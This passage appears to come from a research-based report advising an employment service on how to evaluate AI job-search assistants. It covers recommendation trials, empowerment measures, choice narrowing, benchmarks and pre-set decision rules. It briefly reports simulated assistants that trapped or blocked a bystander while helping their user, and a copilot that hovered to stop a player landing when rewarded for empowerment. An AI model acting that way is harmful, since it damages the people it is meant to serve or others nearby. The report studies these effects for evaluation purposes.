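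An algorithm can try to prevent such crowding by spreading people out. In the French trial with about 800,000 job seekers, Behaghel and colleagues matched people with 40,000 workplaces to maximise total employment, instead of choosing the best match for each person separately. Applications to the recommended firms succeeded 2.7 times as often as applications to the average firm. If job finding rises in proportion to successful applications, moving 6 in every 1,000 applications to such firms would produce the trial's 1% gain (0.006 × 1.7 ≈ 0.01), and no measure of breadth would detect a shift that small.

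In an earlier paper, *Encouraging and Directing Job Search* (2022), the same team, Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues, analysed about 1.2 million job seekers and reported a 2% rise in job finding among women. Redirecting some job seekers eased competition for others where there were many applicants per vacancy, and they estimate that extra competition elsewhere only partly offset this. Broader search can therefore help a whole labour market, provided people do not all move to the same place.

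#### Recent French experiments

Tests of newer algorithms have so far been less complete. The second experiment in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) compared older recommendation algorithms with new ones that account for both what a person wants and how likely they are to be hired. The new ones did much better on clicks and applications, but the experiment was not designed to measure how many more people would find work.

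The paper's model does explain why applications are an imperfect guide to a vacancy's value:

$$\text{value of seeing a vacancy} = p \times \sigma \log\left(1 + e^{\Delta/\sigma}\right)$$

Here *p* is the chance of being hired after applying, and Δ is how far the job exceeds the minimum that would make applying worthwhile, given that chance. σ reflects how much personal tastes vary. In the model, the probability of applying depends only on Δ and σ. Two vacancies can therefore attract applications equally often, but if the chance of being hired is 20% for one and 5% for the other, the first is worth four times as much. In practice, an algorithm that ranked vacancies by predicted applications did nearly as well on the model's measure of job seekers' welfare as one that tried to rank them by value.

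### Searching for live events by chat

An experiment with concert and theatre tickets shows that the design of a search tool can narrow what people consider. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) asked people to find the event they would most like to attend from a list of about 4,000 in New York City. They randomly assigned each person to search the same list with ordinary filters and a search box, with an AI chatbot, or with both.

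The researchers measured how much people valued their choice by asking whether they would rather have a ticket or various sums of cash up to $50. One in 20 participants received what they had chosen, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly.

| | Filters | Chat | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 104 | 156 | 102 |
| Average value of the chosen event | $27.93 | $24.97 | $30.44 |
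| Satisfaction with the event, out of 7 | 5.88 | 5.32 | 6.04 |
| Minutes spent searching | 2.75 | 3.57 | 2.91 |
| Types of event searched, out of 3 | 1.87 | 1.10 | 1.62 |
| Searches for something not on the list | 0.60 | 1.17 | 0.36 |
| Chose one of the first ten events shown | 49.0% | 62.8% | 52.9% |

People with only the chatbot took longest and were least satisfied. They valued their events less than people with both tools did, but the difference between them and people with only the filters could have been due to chance. People with only the filters did not clearly differ from people with both tools, perhaps because half the people with both used only the filters.

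Allu and Kagan suggest two mechanisms, the first of which they call an echo chamber. People with filters could see from a menu that the list contained music, sport, and arts and theatre. People with only the chatbot had to guess, so they asked for what they already had in mind, and sometimes for things that weren't on the list, as when one person asked for "food related events".

The second is prompting fatigue. People with the chatbot spent 37% of their time writing requests and waiting for replies, compared with 3% for people with filters. The chatbot users may have had less patience left to go through the results, and they more often chose one of the first ten.

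The lottery shows that the chatbot caused people to search fewer types of event and to choose from the top of the list more often, but not that these habits caused the lower valuations. Somebody may take an early result because they are tired, or because nothing further down looks better. Filters sorted events by date, while the chatbot put the closest matches to the request first, so stopping early made more sense with the chatbot. Allu and Kagan reply that for a vague request such as "something fun this weekend", the first ten matches are close to arbitrary.

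The harm was concentrated among the 35% of participants who said they had started with no particular event in mind. Their valuations were an estimated $16 lower with chat than with filters, and $21 lower than with both tools. People looking for something specific did about as well with any of the tools. This result is plausible but weaker than it looks, because people reported their intentions after searching. Someone who failed to find a band through the chatbot might later say they had nothing specific in mind.

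The chatbot did equally well with each of three OpenAI models, but the models only wrote its replies. The same software found the events each time, so the experiment does not show whether a better model could find better events. The experiment was also a single online session of a few minutes, unlike ordinary use of a ticket website. A job seeker has more at stake and more time to learn what the website contains.

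As a simple precaution, the employment service could keep the list of occupations visible next to any chatbot. It should also be careful when comparing how widely users search with different designs. With a menu, users can look at another type of event in one click, so a higher count may partly reflect how easy clicking is.

### Separating what users learn from what the system learns

Unfamiliar suggestions can help users discover new interests, and can also give the system data that improve its later suggestions. A trial that only compares a system that makes such suggestions with an ordinary one cannot separate these two benefits.

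Mahajan and colleagues separated them with four groups of users on Facebook Watch. In two groups, about 6% of the videos shown came from creators the user did not know but might like. One of these groups and one of the other two received recommendations from a model trained partly on data from such exploration. The remaining two groups received recommendations from a model trained without it. The researchers gave both models the same amount of training data, so that neither benefited from having more.

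The main measure was the number of strong connections, meaning creators whose videos a user engaged with repeatedly within a set period. The table shows changes over four weeks, compared with the first group.

| Unfamiliar videos shown | Exploration data used in training | Strong connections | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | (comparison) | (comparison) |
| Yes | No | +0.55% | −0.53% |
| No | Yes | No clear change | +0.28% |
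| Yes | Yes | +3.50% | No clear change |

The second row shows the direct effect on users. They formed slightly more connections but engaged less overall, a short-term drawback of showing them videos they might not like. The third row shows how much the data helped the system, since these users saw no extra unfamiliar videos. If the two effects simply added up, users with both would have had about 0.55% more strong connections. They had 3.50% more, so most of the gain required both. The better-trained model was probably better at choosing which unfamiliar videos to show.

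The employment service could do the same with one or two unfamiliar vacancies among the ten. If it tested only the vacancies, without using the responses to improve the assistant, it might find the drawbacks and miss most of the benefit. It would also need a better outcome measure than the one used by the researchers, who all worked for Facebook's owner, Meta. The number of creators that people keep watching does not show whether those people are better off.

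Even a comparison of four groups misses some benefits, because all users share the same catalogue. If exploration helps a little-known creator find an audience, users in the control group benefit too, and the difference between the groups shrinks. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by dividing the videos as well as the users. For example, 5% of users explore their own 5% of the videos, and a control group of the same size gets a separate 5%. In a test on a large short-video platform, reserving places for new and little-known videos raised the number that reached various levels of popularity over three months by about 50%. The service could divide employers in the same way to see whether small firms get more applicants, but job seekers in each group would then see only part of the market, which is harder to justify for jobs than for videos.

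### When a narrower search is better

Looking at options takes time, so at some point a sensible person stops. Suppose that vacancies vary evenly in value from 0 to 100 points and arrive in random order, and that reading each one costs 2 points of effort. If the best vacancy so far is worth *v*, the next one beats it with probability (100 − *v*)/100, by an average of (100 − *v*)/2. The expected gain from one more look is therefore

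$$\frac{(100 - v)^2}{200}$$

This equals the cost of 2 points when *v* is 80. The job seeker should take the first vacancy worth 80 or more, and will read five vacancies on average to find it.

Now compare two assistants. The first removes the worse half of the vacancies, and the second leaves them all in but summarises each so well that reading it costs 1 point instead of 2. The same reasoning gives these averages:

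| | Vacancies read | Value of the one chosen | Value minus effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 5.0 | 90.0 | 80.0 |
| Removes the worse half | 3.5 | 92.9 | 85.9 |
| Halves the effort of reading | 7.1 | 92.9 | 85.9 |

The two assistants are equally good for the user, but one reduces the number of vacancies read and the other increases it, so a change in breadth alone does not show whether an assistant helps. The example assumes that people know the range of jobs on offer and judge each one correctly, which few job seekers can do. Experts come closest, such as a welder who knows every shipyard on the coast and may rightly stop after one advert because it is from the best employer.

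An experiment on simple choices supports the idea that people can do better while exploring less. In *Similarity and Consistency in Algorithm-Guided Exploration* (Bao, Danwitz and colleagues, 2022), about 600 people chose repeatedly among ten boxes that paid different average amounts. After three rounds alone, some people received advice from one of three versions of an algorithm, which differed in how much they explored, while a control group continued without advice. All three versions improved people's choices. People were more willing to follow an algorithm that explored less than they did, perhaps because consistent advice seems more expert.

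Part of the benefit probably comes from replacing random exploration, in which people choose erratically. Bao and colleagues distinguish this from directed exploration, in which people try the options they know least about. Earlier research suggests that people often explore randomly too much. But the best box in each round stayed the best throughout, which suits an adviser that settles on one box early. The same willingness to follow consistent advice could be harmful in a job market that changes.

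Altmann and colleagues cite a study in which requiring job seekers to search more broadly may have backfired by reducing the number who found work. Users also don't always object to narrow recommendations. In *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders*, Sun, Akella and colleagues (2023) interviewed 17 active users of a film recommendation website. Most of those asked said it had at some point kept recommending the same sort of film, but 6 of the 10 who gave an opinion about this were neutral, saying that either narrow or broad recommendations could be useful. These interviews are better evidence of how users feel than of how much a job seeker could lose from a narrow search, because missing a good film does little harm.

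### Telling efficient search from lost capacity

If the assistant's users look at fewer options, they may be searching efficiently or may have forgotten how to search. The service's operators can't tell which from logs collected while the assistant is on, so they have to observe how people search without it.

In the ten-box task, Bao and colleagues had people work alone before they received advice, which measured their natural tendency to explore. To test whether people lose some of their capacity to explore after receiving advice, a researcher could add a final round without advice, with ten new boxes, for both the advised and control groups. The table shows three possible results for the advised group, using invented numbers.

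| | Boxes tried during the advice phase | Boxes tried in the final round | Choices needed to find the best new box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Advised group, if it searched efficiently | 4 | 7 | 15 |
| Advised group, if it now explores too little | 4 | 4 | 28 |
| Advised group, if it now explores badly | 4 | 7 | 28 |

In the second row, people explore less only while they have good advice. In the last row, they try as many boxes as the control group but take much longer, perhaps because they keep going back to boxes they already know are poor. Counting boxes alone would not reveal that problem.

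New boxes are important because the advised group has seen fewer of the old ones. If the final round used the same boxes, that group might do worse because it knew less about them, even if it could search just as well.

The researcher can also change which box is best partway through a round. If the best box starts paying less, everyone who uses it gets a signal to look elsewhere, so the test measures how well they search once they know they need to. If the old box pays the same but another becomes better, only people who still occasionally try other boxes will find out. This second test is harder and can penalise people who have good reason to stop looking, so the researcher should tell both groups beforehand that the payments may change.

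The employment service's forklift-licence exercise already tests the first kind of change. To test the second, the service can give some participants a fictional client in a trade that neither group has searched before. The client's usual employers keep replying throughout, but a new hospital opens halfway through the exercise and advertises better jobs under a different occupation. The service records how many participants find a suitable alternative, how long they take and which occupations they try. To avoid rewarding aimless browsing, it could pay participants for the quality of the job they find, minus a small charge for each vacancy they open.

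## Measuring which options remain within a user's reach

The website's logs record which options people took, but not which others they had. For example, two job seekers may each send ten applications, all to warehouses, although one could start as a bus driver next week and the other has no alternative.

The alternatives open to a person depend on the person's skills, on employers, and on the tool, which can put an option out of reach by not showing it. Withdrawal tests show what people can do without the tool, but only on the tasks the researcher sets. Researchers in robotics and AI have proposed a more general measure, called empowerment, of how much a person's actions can determine what happens next.

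### Calculating empowerment

Empowerment uses mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here, it is how much better an observer could predict the state a person ends up in after learning which action the person took:

$$\text{mutual information} = \text{uncertainty about the state} - \text{uncertainty left once the action is known}$$

Empowerment is the largest value this can take across all the ways the person might choose among the available actions. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) credits the measure to Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005).

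Suppose a job seeker has four possible actions, and each reliably leads to a job with a different employer. Uncertainty about the result is greatest, at 2 bits, when the person is equally likely to take any of the four. Knowing the action removes all of that uncertainty, so empowerment is 2 bits. If the four actions lead to only two employers, empowerment is 1 bit. The table adds two cases in which actions are unreliable.

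| Where the four actions lead | Uncertainty about the state | Uncertainty left once the action is known | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four different states, reliably | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Two different states, reliably | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| The intended state 70% of the time, each of the other three 10% | 2 bits | 1.36 bits | 0.64 bits |
| Any of the four states, at random | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |

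In the last row, all four results happen equally often, but the person cannot influence which one happens. The third row is worth less than two reliable options.

Empowerment is the largest possible value, so it does not depend on a person's habits. Someone who always applies to warehouses still has 2 bits of empowerment if the other three actions would have worked.

Measuring a user's remaining options is difficult because the researcher must know where each untried action would have led. A computer can play out every move in a simple game, but nobody can do that for a job market. The result also depends on what counts as a separate state and how far ahead the researcher looks. Treating every vacancy as its own state gives far more bits than treating all warehouse jobs as one. A full-time forklift course leaves someone with fewer options this month but more next year.

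### Helping people without guessing their goals

An assistant usually has to infer what its user wants, and it can be wrong. Du and colleagues tried an assistant that instead increases the user's empowerment. In one simulation, blocks surrounded a person on a grid, and the assistant could move them. When the assistant had a list of two possible goal squares and one was the real goal, the person always reached it, taking 2.6 steps on average. When the real goal was missing from the list, the person reached it only 55% of the time. Sometimes the assistant pushed a block onto the goal, and the person could only wait beside it. The assistant that maximised empowerment had no list of goals. With its help, the person reached the goal every time but took 4.8 steps.

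The researchers then recruited 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a difficult game in which players fire thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A computer copilot could override the player's commands but received no information about where the flags were. Each person played 50 games with a copilot trained on the game's ordinary rewards and 50 with one that also received a small bonus for empowerment. They landed in 17% of games with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the empowerment copilot. They also rated their control of the lander higher with the empowerment copilot (4.7 against 3.6 out of 7), but this difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions they had asked. Players had a copilot in both conditions, so the comparison does not show how much either copilot improved on flying alone, or whether anyone became a better pilot.

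Calculating empowerment was too slow for training alongside live players, so the bonus used an approximation. The computer simulated ten random flights from the lander's current position and calculated the variance of their final positions. This differs from empowerment in two ways. First, variance depends more on how far apart the final positions are than on how many there are. If a lander can end up only at 0 or 100, the variance is 2,500. Adding 33 and 67 doubles its options but lowers the variance to about 1,400. Second, a gusty area would score highly because the wind scatters the lander, even though the pilot has no more control there. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation assumes equal noise everywhere.

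Rewarding empowerment can also cause failure. When the researchers made the empowerment bonus too large, the copilot hovered and stopped the player from landing, because a hovering craft can reach far more places than a landed one.

### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to assistants that suggest code as a programmer types. The paper's assistant completes the predictable parts and stops where the programmer has a real choice to make.

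To train it, they cut existing programs at random points. A language model then estimated how likely each following piece of text was, and they kept the longest continuation whose combined probability stayed above a threshold. Suppose the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.5. The running product is 0.99, 0.96, 0.91 and 0.46. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to write the first three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

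The reasoning is that typing predictable text has little effect on what the program becomes. But unpredictable text can also have little effect. A variable's name, for example, is hard to guess but doesn't change what the program does.

Ellis and colleagues also start from "effective empowerment", the mutual information for the actions people tend to take, instead of the largest possible value. This is easier to estimate but, like behavioural records, doesn't count alternatives a person never uses.

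A study with 18 programmers compared two assistants that used the same small language model from 2024. One had the new training, and the other had only a limit on the length of its suggestions. Each person attempted a problem alone for 25 minutes, then for 15 minutes with each assistant in random order. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which assistant was which.

| | New training | Length limit only |
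|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 14 | 4 |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference for the new assistant is fairly convincing for such a small study, though the true share who would prefer it could be anywhere from about 52% to 94%. The other rows are harder to interpret. The new assistant made fewer suggestions, so although people accepted a larger share of them, they accepted only about 17 each, compared with 21 from the other assistant. They also deleted fewer characters with the new assistant, but its suggestions were about half as long. If accepted suggestions were of average length, people deleted 22% of the new assistant's text and 16% of the other's.

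None of these measures shows whether people solved more problems. The paper's largest result, a success rate 192% higher than with an assistant trained in a more standard way, comes from a test in which another language model played the programmer. Such a test can show that suggestions are usable, but not whether a person would understand the finished code or be able to write the next program unaided.

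### Better scores with fewer choices

A tool can also help by taking options away. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2026), 1,600 people played a wildfire-fighting game on a grid of 100 forest tiles. On each turn, the player puts out one burning tile while the fire spreads from the others. The final score is the number of healthy tiles left.

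An AI scores every burning tile from 0 for the worst choice to 1 for the best. The player may choose only from tiles that score within a set distance, ε (epsilon), of the best. If the scores are 1, 0.95, 0.91, 0.6 and 0, then an ε of 0.1 leaves the first three. The player therefore gets several choices on turns when several tiles score close to the best, and only one when the best tile scores well above the rest. This limit is stricter than an ordinary suggestion because the player cannot overrule it.

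#### Tuning the number of choices

An ε of 1 lets the player choose any tile, and an ε of 0 leaves almost no choice. The best value in between depends on how good the AI and the players are, so the designers must find it by experiment. They add a small random amount to the ratings of all tiles except the best, so that the available choices change gradually with ε. Nearby values of ε then give similar average results, and games played at one value provide information about the other.

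The tuning method divides the range of ε, from 0 to 1, in half and tries the midpoint of each half, 0.25 and 0.75. It discards any part whose results are too poor for it to contain the best value, halves what remains, and repeats with more games at each step. Straitouri and colleagues tested this using results from 16,000 games people had already played at about 40 values of ε. The method found the best value in those data, but the test does not show how well it would work live, with players who are still learning.

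#### What the scores show

The best values of ε were between about 0.08 and 0.12. Players with this support lost 29.65% fewer tiles than players with a free choice and 2.31% fewer than the AI alone. If players with a free choice lost a hypothetical average of 40 tiles, supported players would lose about 28.1 and the AI alone about 28.8. Most of the improvement over unaided play therefore comes from the AI, and in this example the player saves less than one additional tile per game.

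The 30% gain is good evidence that restricting choices can improve outcomes, at least in what the researchers call a toy game. The 2% gain is less certain because the researchers used the same games to pick the best values of ε and to measure the gain, which tends to overstate it. They don't report confirming the gain with a second group of players.

The experiment did not test how well players choose after support is withdrawn. Each person played ten games with a mixture of ε values, so people who had just had support played some of the free-choice games. The 30% would understate the benefit if support had taught them which tiles to choose, and overstate it if they had stopped thinking for themselves. A researcher could run a withdrawal test that removes support after ten games and compares players who had it in every game with players who had none.

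The researcher could also change how the fire spreads without retraining the AI. The AI's choices might then leave out the right tile. Even a player who recognised the change couldn't choose that tile, whereas a player given an ordinary suggestion could ignore it.

### When more options are not better

In the wildfire game, players with lower empowerment saved more of the forest. If eight burning tiles each lead to a different result, a player who can choose any of them has 3 bits of empowerment on that turn, while a player limited to two of them has only 1 bit.

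Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, argue that empowerment has no clear connection to whether people can achieve their goals. An assistant that maximised it would offer as many options as possible, however confusing. They propose a measure that starts from each goal a person might have and estimates the chance, *C*, that they would achieve it, given how people actually behave:

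$$\text{power} = \log_2 \sum_{\text{goals}} C^2$$

They prefer a power of 2, which gives more weight to goals that people can achieve reliably. Someone who can achieve any of four goals for certain still has 2 bits. But people who make mistakes get less from a long menu. Suppose each option serves a different goal, and the person is about 7.4 times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular other option.

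| Options on the menu | Chance of picking the one they want | Power under the new measure | Empowerment of a person who never errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits | 1 bit |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits | 2.58 bits |
| 30 | 20% | 0.31 bits | 4.91 bits |

Six is the best of these menus under the new measure, while ordinary empowerment keeps rising.

This accounts for confusion but not for worthless options. Suppose the job-search assistant makes four more jobs reachable, all 200 miles away and paying less than the fare to get there. For a person who never errs, going from four options to eight adds 1 bit on either measure, though nobody is better off. Heitzig and Potham count all possible goals equally and require the list of goals to cover every possible state, including states that few people want. They do this because an assistant could be wrong about which goals matter. Their paper is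 also theoretical and has no data from users.

The employment service could avoid part of this problem by first asking job seekers which occupations they would accept. It could then estimate *C* directly in a paid exercise by randomly assigning each participant a target from that list, such as finding a suitable care job within ten minutes. Because the service picks the target, the results do not depend on where people usually look. In an invented example with eight targets, suppose 90% of the assistant's users succeed with each of four common occupations, but only 20% with each of four unusual ones. Without the assistant, the figures are 70% and 50%. The average success rate is 55% with the assistant and 60% without it. The formula reverses this ranking when applied to these group figures, giving 1.77 bits with the assistant and 1.57 without it, because it gives more weight to reliable success.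 The service should report the success rate for each target as well as any single total.

### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant that gives its user more options can reduce someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated a small grid containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes to help the user. They generated 400 layouts and measured whether the bystander's effective empowerment was lower than with an assistant that acted at random.

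| What the assistant could do | Layouts where the bystander lost, if it maximised the user's empowerment | Layouts where the bystander lost, if it inferred the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, the assistant stayed on the bystander's goal. In another, it left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go to that corner. An assistant that valued both people's empowerment equally reduced the harm to the bystander, but its user reached fewer goals.

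These rates are weak evidence of how often real assistants harm other people, because everyone in the experiment was simulated, a 5-by-5 grid makes it easy to get in somebody's way, and the paper's definition counts any loss, however small. The large differences within the last two rows are more informative, because they show that the harm depends on the assistant's objective as well as on how crowded the space is.

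Job seekers compete for vacancies much as the simulated people compete for space, but advising some job seekers does not necessarily harm the others. In the Danish trial, people without advice did no worse where many others had it. The employment service could make the same comparison.

### Scoring an assistant's replies

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, offer a much cheaper test that needs no users. They define human agency as the capacity to shape one's future deliberately through one's actions. Language models wrote 3,000 simulated requests to test whether an assistant does six things:

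- asks for missing information
- respects the user's values, even unusual ones
- corrects false claims
- leaves important decisions to the user
- encourages learning
- declines to act as a friend, partner or professional adviser

Another language model scores each reply, starting from 10 points and deducting points for specified faults. In one request, a statistics student wants help working out why a measure of fit keeps falling, but doesn't want the answer explained directly. A reply that suggested an experiment and asked guiding questions scored 10. A reply that explained the answer lost 7 points for that and enough for other faults to reach the minimum score of 0.

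Sturgeon and colleagues found low to moderate support for agency across 25 models. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on respecting users' values, so an overall score can hide an important weakness. Some of the marking is also debatable, since an experienced user may prefer an immediate answer to a clarifying question, and some people want a chatbot as a companion. Sturgeon and colleagues discourage treating the benchmark as an objective measure of agency or a score to maximise, and call for randomised trials of the behaviours it tests.

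The benchmark measures what an assistant writes, not what happens to the people who read it, but the employment service could still use the same method to screen tools before a trial. The service might write a few hundred requests in its users' own words, such as "Should I drop my course and take this job?", and have careers advisers mark a sample of the replies. If an assistant regularly tells people to quit without asking about their circumstances, the service can fix or reject it before any job seeker uses it.

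## Deciding whether to keep, change or withdraw the tool

Suppose an assistant helps people find work but leaves them worse at searching alone. The employment service then has one reason to keep it and another to withdraw it, and once the results are in, people will tend to stress whichever reason suits them. The service should therefore write down, before the trial, which results would lead it to keep, change or withdraw the assistant.

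### A rule fixed before the trial

The service could decide to keep the assistant only if three conditions are met. First, more people must be in work at week twelve, with the whole 95% confidence interval for the increase above zero. Second, unassisted performance, measured by a withdrawal test scored out of 100, must not fall by more than 2 points. Third, exploration, measured as the share of people who find a suitable alternative for the fictional client when a better employer opens, must not fall by more than 5 percentage points. The second and third limits are non-inferiority margins. Exploration is measured with the exercise because the Danish trial showed that breadth of search in the website's logs is a poor guide.

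| Effect on jobs | Effect on the two abilities | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement shown | Losses beyond both margins ruled out | Keep |
| Improvement shown | A loss beyond either margin shown | Change the assistant and test it again |
| Improvement shown | Still unclear for at least one | Keep it for a fixed period and collect more data |
| A worthwhile improvement ruled out | Any | Withdraw |
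| Still unclear | Any | Extend the trial, or do not launch |

The service doesn't need to correct for running three tests, because the assistant has to pass all of them. An assistant that doesn't meet one of the conditions has at most a 2.5% chance of passing that test, however many other tests there are. But requiring every pass also makes good assistants fail more often. If each test has 80% power and the results are independent, an assistant that meets all three conditions will pass all three tests only 51% of the time (0.8³). Raising that to 80% requires about 93% power on each test, which takes about one and a half times as many people.

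### "No significant loss" is not enough

Suppose former users of the assistant score 1 point lower on the withdrawal test than people who never had it, with a 95% interval from −3.5 to +1.5. The interval includes zero, so the loss is not statistically significant. But it also includes a loss of 3 points, which the service's operators had said they would not accept, so the result doesn't show that the users kept their skill.

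To show that, the whole interval must lie above −2. Significance is a separate matter, as these invented results illustrate:

| Estimated change | 95% interval | Statistically significant loss? | Loss of more than 2 points ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3.5 to +1.5 | No | No |
| −1 | −1.8 to −0.2 | Yes | Yes |
| +0.5 | −1.5 to +2.5 | No | Yes |
| −5 | −7.5 to −2.5 | Yes | No |

The assistant in the second row does cause a small loss, but one the service had agreed to tolerate.

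If scores have a standard deviation of 34 points, as in the repeated fractions experiment, the interval in the first row comes from about 1,400 people per group. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a 2-point loss, the service needs about 4,500 people per group if there is truly no loss, and about 18,000 if the true loss is 1 point. A small trial is therefore more likely to find "no significant loss" and less likely to show that skill was preserved.

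Researchers sometimes mistake a non-significant difference for evidence of no loss. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) compared help designed to improve learning with ordinary recommendations. They had predicted that people would learn at least as much with the designed help, and they counted the prediction as supported because the difference was not significant. But in their first experiment, the intervals for both groups of participants included a loss of more than a quarter of a standard deviation, which is larger than the delayed gain Contractor and Reyes found from studying with AI.

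### Weighing a gain now against a loss later

The calculation for outages can also help the service set its margin. With a gain of 5 points when the assistant is on and a loss of 5 when it is off, a user who is unassisted for 10% of decisions gains 4 points on average, and the balance disappears if unassisted decisions matter nine times as much. In general, if *q* is the share of unassisted decisions and *w* is how much more each one matters, then

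$$\text{largest loss worth accepting} = \frac{(1-q) \times \text{gain}}{q \times w}$$

The service can use this to check its margin. With a gain of 5 points, *q* at 10% and *w* at 1, it could accept a loss of up to 45 points. A margin of 2 points would make sense only if unassisted decisions mattered 22.5 times as much as assisted ones. If the service can't justify such a large weight, its margin is probably too strict, and it may reject a tool that would help people.

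A stricter margin than the formula gives may be justified. The 5-point gain is an estimate, and the lower end of its interval may be only 2 points. The share of unassisted decisions could jump from 10% to 100% if the supplier goes out of business. A loss measured after nine weeks may also be larger after two years. A margin for exploration is harder to calculate because exploring can't be converted into a fixed number of jobs. The service could estimate how often its users' usual employers stop hiring and, when that happens, how much longer people who find no alternative stay out of work.

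### Who should set the weights and the margin

The supplier benefits from a wide margin because it makes the product more likely to pass. The service might also prefer a wide margin if it has already paid for the assistant. Job seekers bear most of the loss, so they should have a say in setting the margin, along with advisers who have seen what happens when people lose a job a second time. In a hospital, patients bear the consequences when doctors lose skill, so doctors shouldn't set the margin alone.

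Even when nobody discusses weights, somebody chooses them. Buçinca and colleagues trained software to decide what help to give, using a score that combined the accuracy of the current decision, *p*, with the accuracy of a later unassisted one, *d*:

$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda) \times p + \lambda \times d$$

The designer picks λ, the weight on later unassisted decisions; assisted decisions get the remaining 1 − λ. This choice can determine which version of a tool scores higher, even when the two weights are equal. In an invented example, one version adds 10 points to assisted decisions but takes 4 from later unassisted ones, while another adds 4 points to assisted decisions and 3 to later unassisted ones. The first version scores higher at a λ of 0.4 (4.4 against 3.6), and the second scores higher at 0.5 (3.5 against 3).

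The service could instead let users choose. Somebody three weeks from eviction may want the fastest route to any job, while a seasonal worker who searches every autumn has more reason to stay good at searching. People's preferences also differ. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 21 people managed a simulated investment portfolio with two assistants. One recommended funds, and the other asked for the person's own reasoning and commented on it. The participants were evenly split over which they preferred.

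But users can choose well only if they know what they are giving up, and losing skill is hard to notice. Developers in METR's study believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Leaving help optional also changes who gets it. When Buçinca and colleagues put the AI's advice behind a button, people who said they enjoyed thinking hard pressed it 52% of the time, and the others 21%.

The service could let users choose, tell them what the trial found, and set a default that passes the rule. It should test this arrangement like any other version, by randomly giving some people the choice and others only the default.

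### Groups that lose, and false alarms

A tool can pass all three tests on average and still harm some of its users. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI that advised on every financial decision with one that sometimes gave no advice. The selective AI made people who considered themselves knowledgeable more likely to accept the advice they did get, and tended to make the others less likely to accept it. These effects would have partly cancelled out in an average over all users. The study mainly measured acceptance, so its result is more about how people respond to a tool than how well they do with it.

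Finding such differences takes many people. Suppose half of the 6,000 job seekers in the invented trial are new to job searching, and the assistant raises job finding by 5 points among them (95% interval 1.5 to 8.5) and by 1 point among the rest (−2.5 to 4.5). Only the newcomers' result is significant, but chance could explain the 4-point difference between the groups (−1 to 9), so the trial doesn't show that the assistant works only for newcomers. A trial needs four times as many people to detect a difference between two equal halves as reliably as an overall effect of the same size.

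The opposite risk is finding harm that isn't there, since checking groups separately multiplies the number of tests. With 5 measures in 6 groups, an assistant with no effect has a 53% chance (1 − 0.975³⁰) of appearing significantly harmful in at least one of the 30 results, if they are independent. The usual correction divides the permitted false-positive risk by the number of tests, but this makes real harms easier to miss. The service could choose in advance two or three groups it has reason to worry about and test those properly. It should check any other sign of harm with new participants.

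Buçinca and colleagues' work shows why it matters to check a result. In their first experiment, with 316 people, those who did not much enjoy thinking hard learned more from help designed for learning than from help designed for accuracy (*p* = 0.02). In the second, with 964 people, the difference was not significant. The first result may have been due to chance. Alternatively, the researchers suggest, people had less to learn from in the second experiment because it had only 15 practice questions instead of 21.

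### Changes worth testing against the original

If the assistant helps people find work but weakens their search skills, the service has a reason to try changing it before withdrawing it. The guided tutor in the Turkish schools showed that a redesign can make a difference. The service should randomly assign people to the original, the changed version or no assistant, because the changed version may be better than the original but still worse than having no assistant.

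The first test can be whether the change protects skill, because this requires fewer people. Detecting an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations on the withdrawal test takes about 700 people in each group. Showing that the new version keeps the original's benefit takes many more. If 42% of people find work with either version, ruling out a loss of more than 1 percentage point takes about 38,000 people in each group, and ruling out a loss of more than 2 points takes about 9,600.

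#### Help that adapts to the user

Buçinca and colleagues asked people to choose the better of two exercise plans for a fictional person, such as a cook who wanted to become more flexible. For each question, the software could give no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a recommendation with an explanation only if the person pressed a button. It chose among these based on how well the person had done so far and how much they enjoyed thinking. It had learned how to choose from the records of 142 earlier participants, using reinforcement learning, which finds the actions followed by the best results in each situation.

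In both experiments, people generally made better choices with the version designed for accuracy than when they got a recommendation and explanation every time. In the first experiment, those who enjoyed thinking hard were right 75% of the time with this version, compared with 59% for people alone and 71% for the AI alone.

These results probably overstate what a real tool could do, because the researchers gave the software information that no real assistant has, namely when the AI was wrong. The software learned to withhold help in those cases. There were only two plans to choose from, so knowing that the recommendation was wrong also meant knowing the right answer. A fairer test would give the software only the AI's own confidence estimate.

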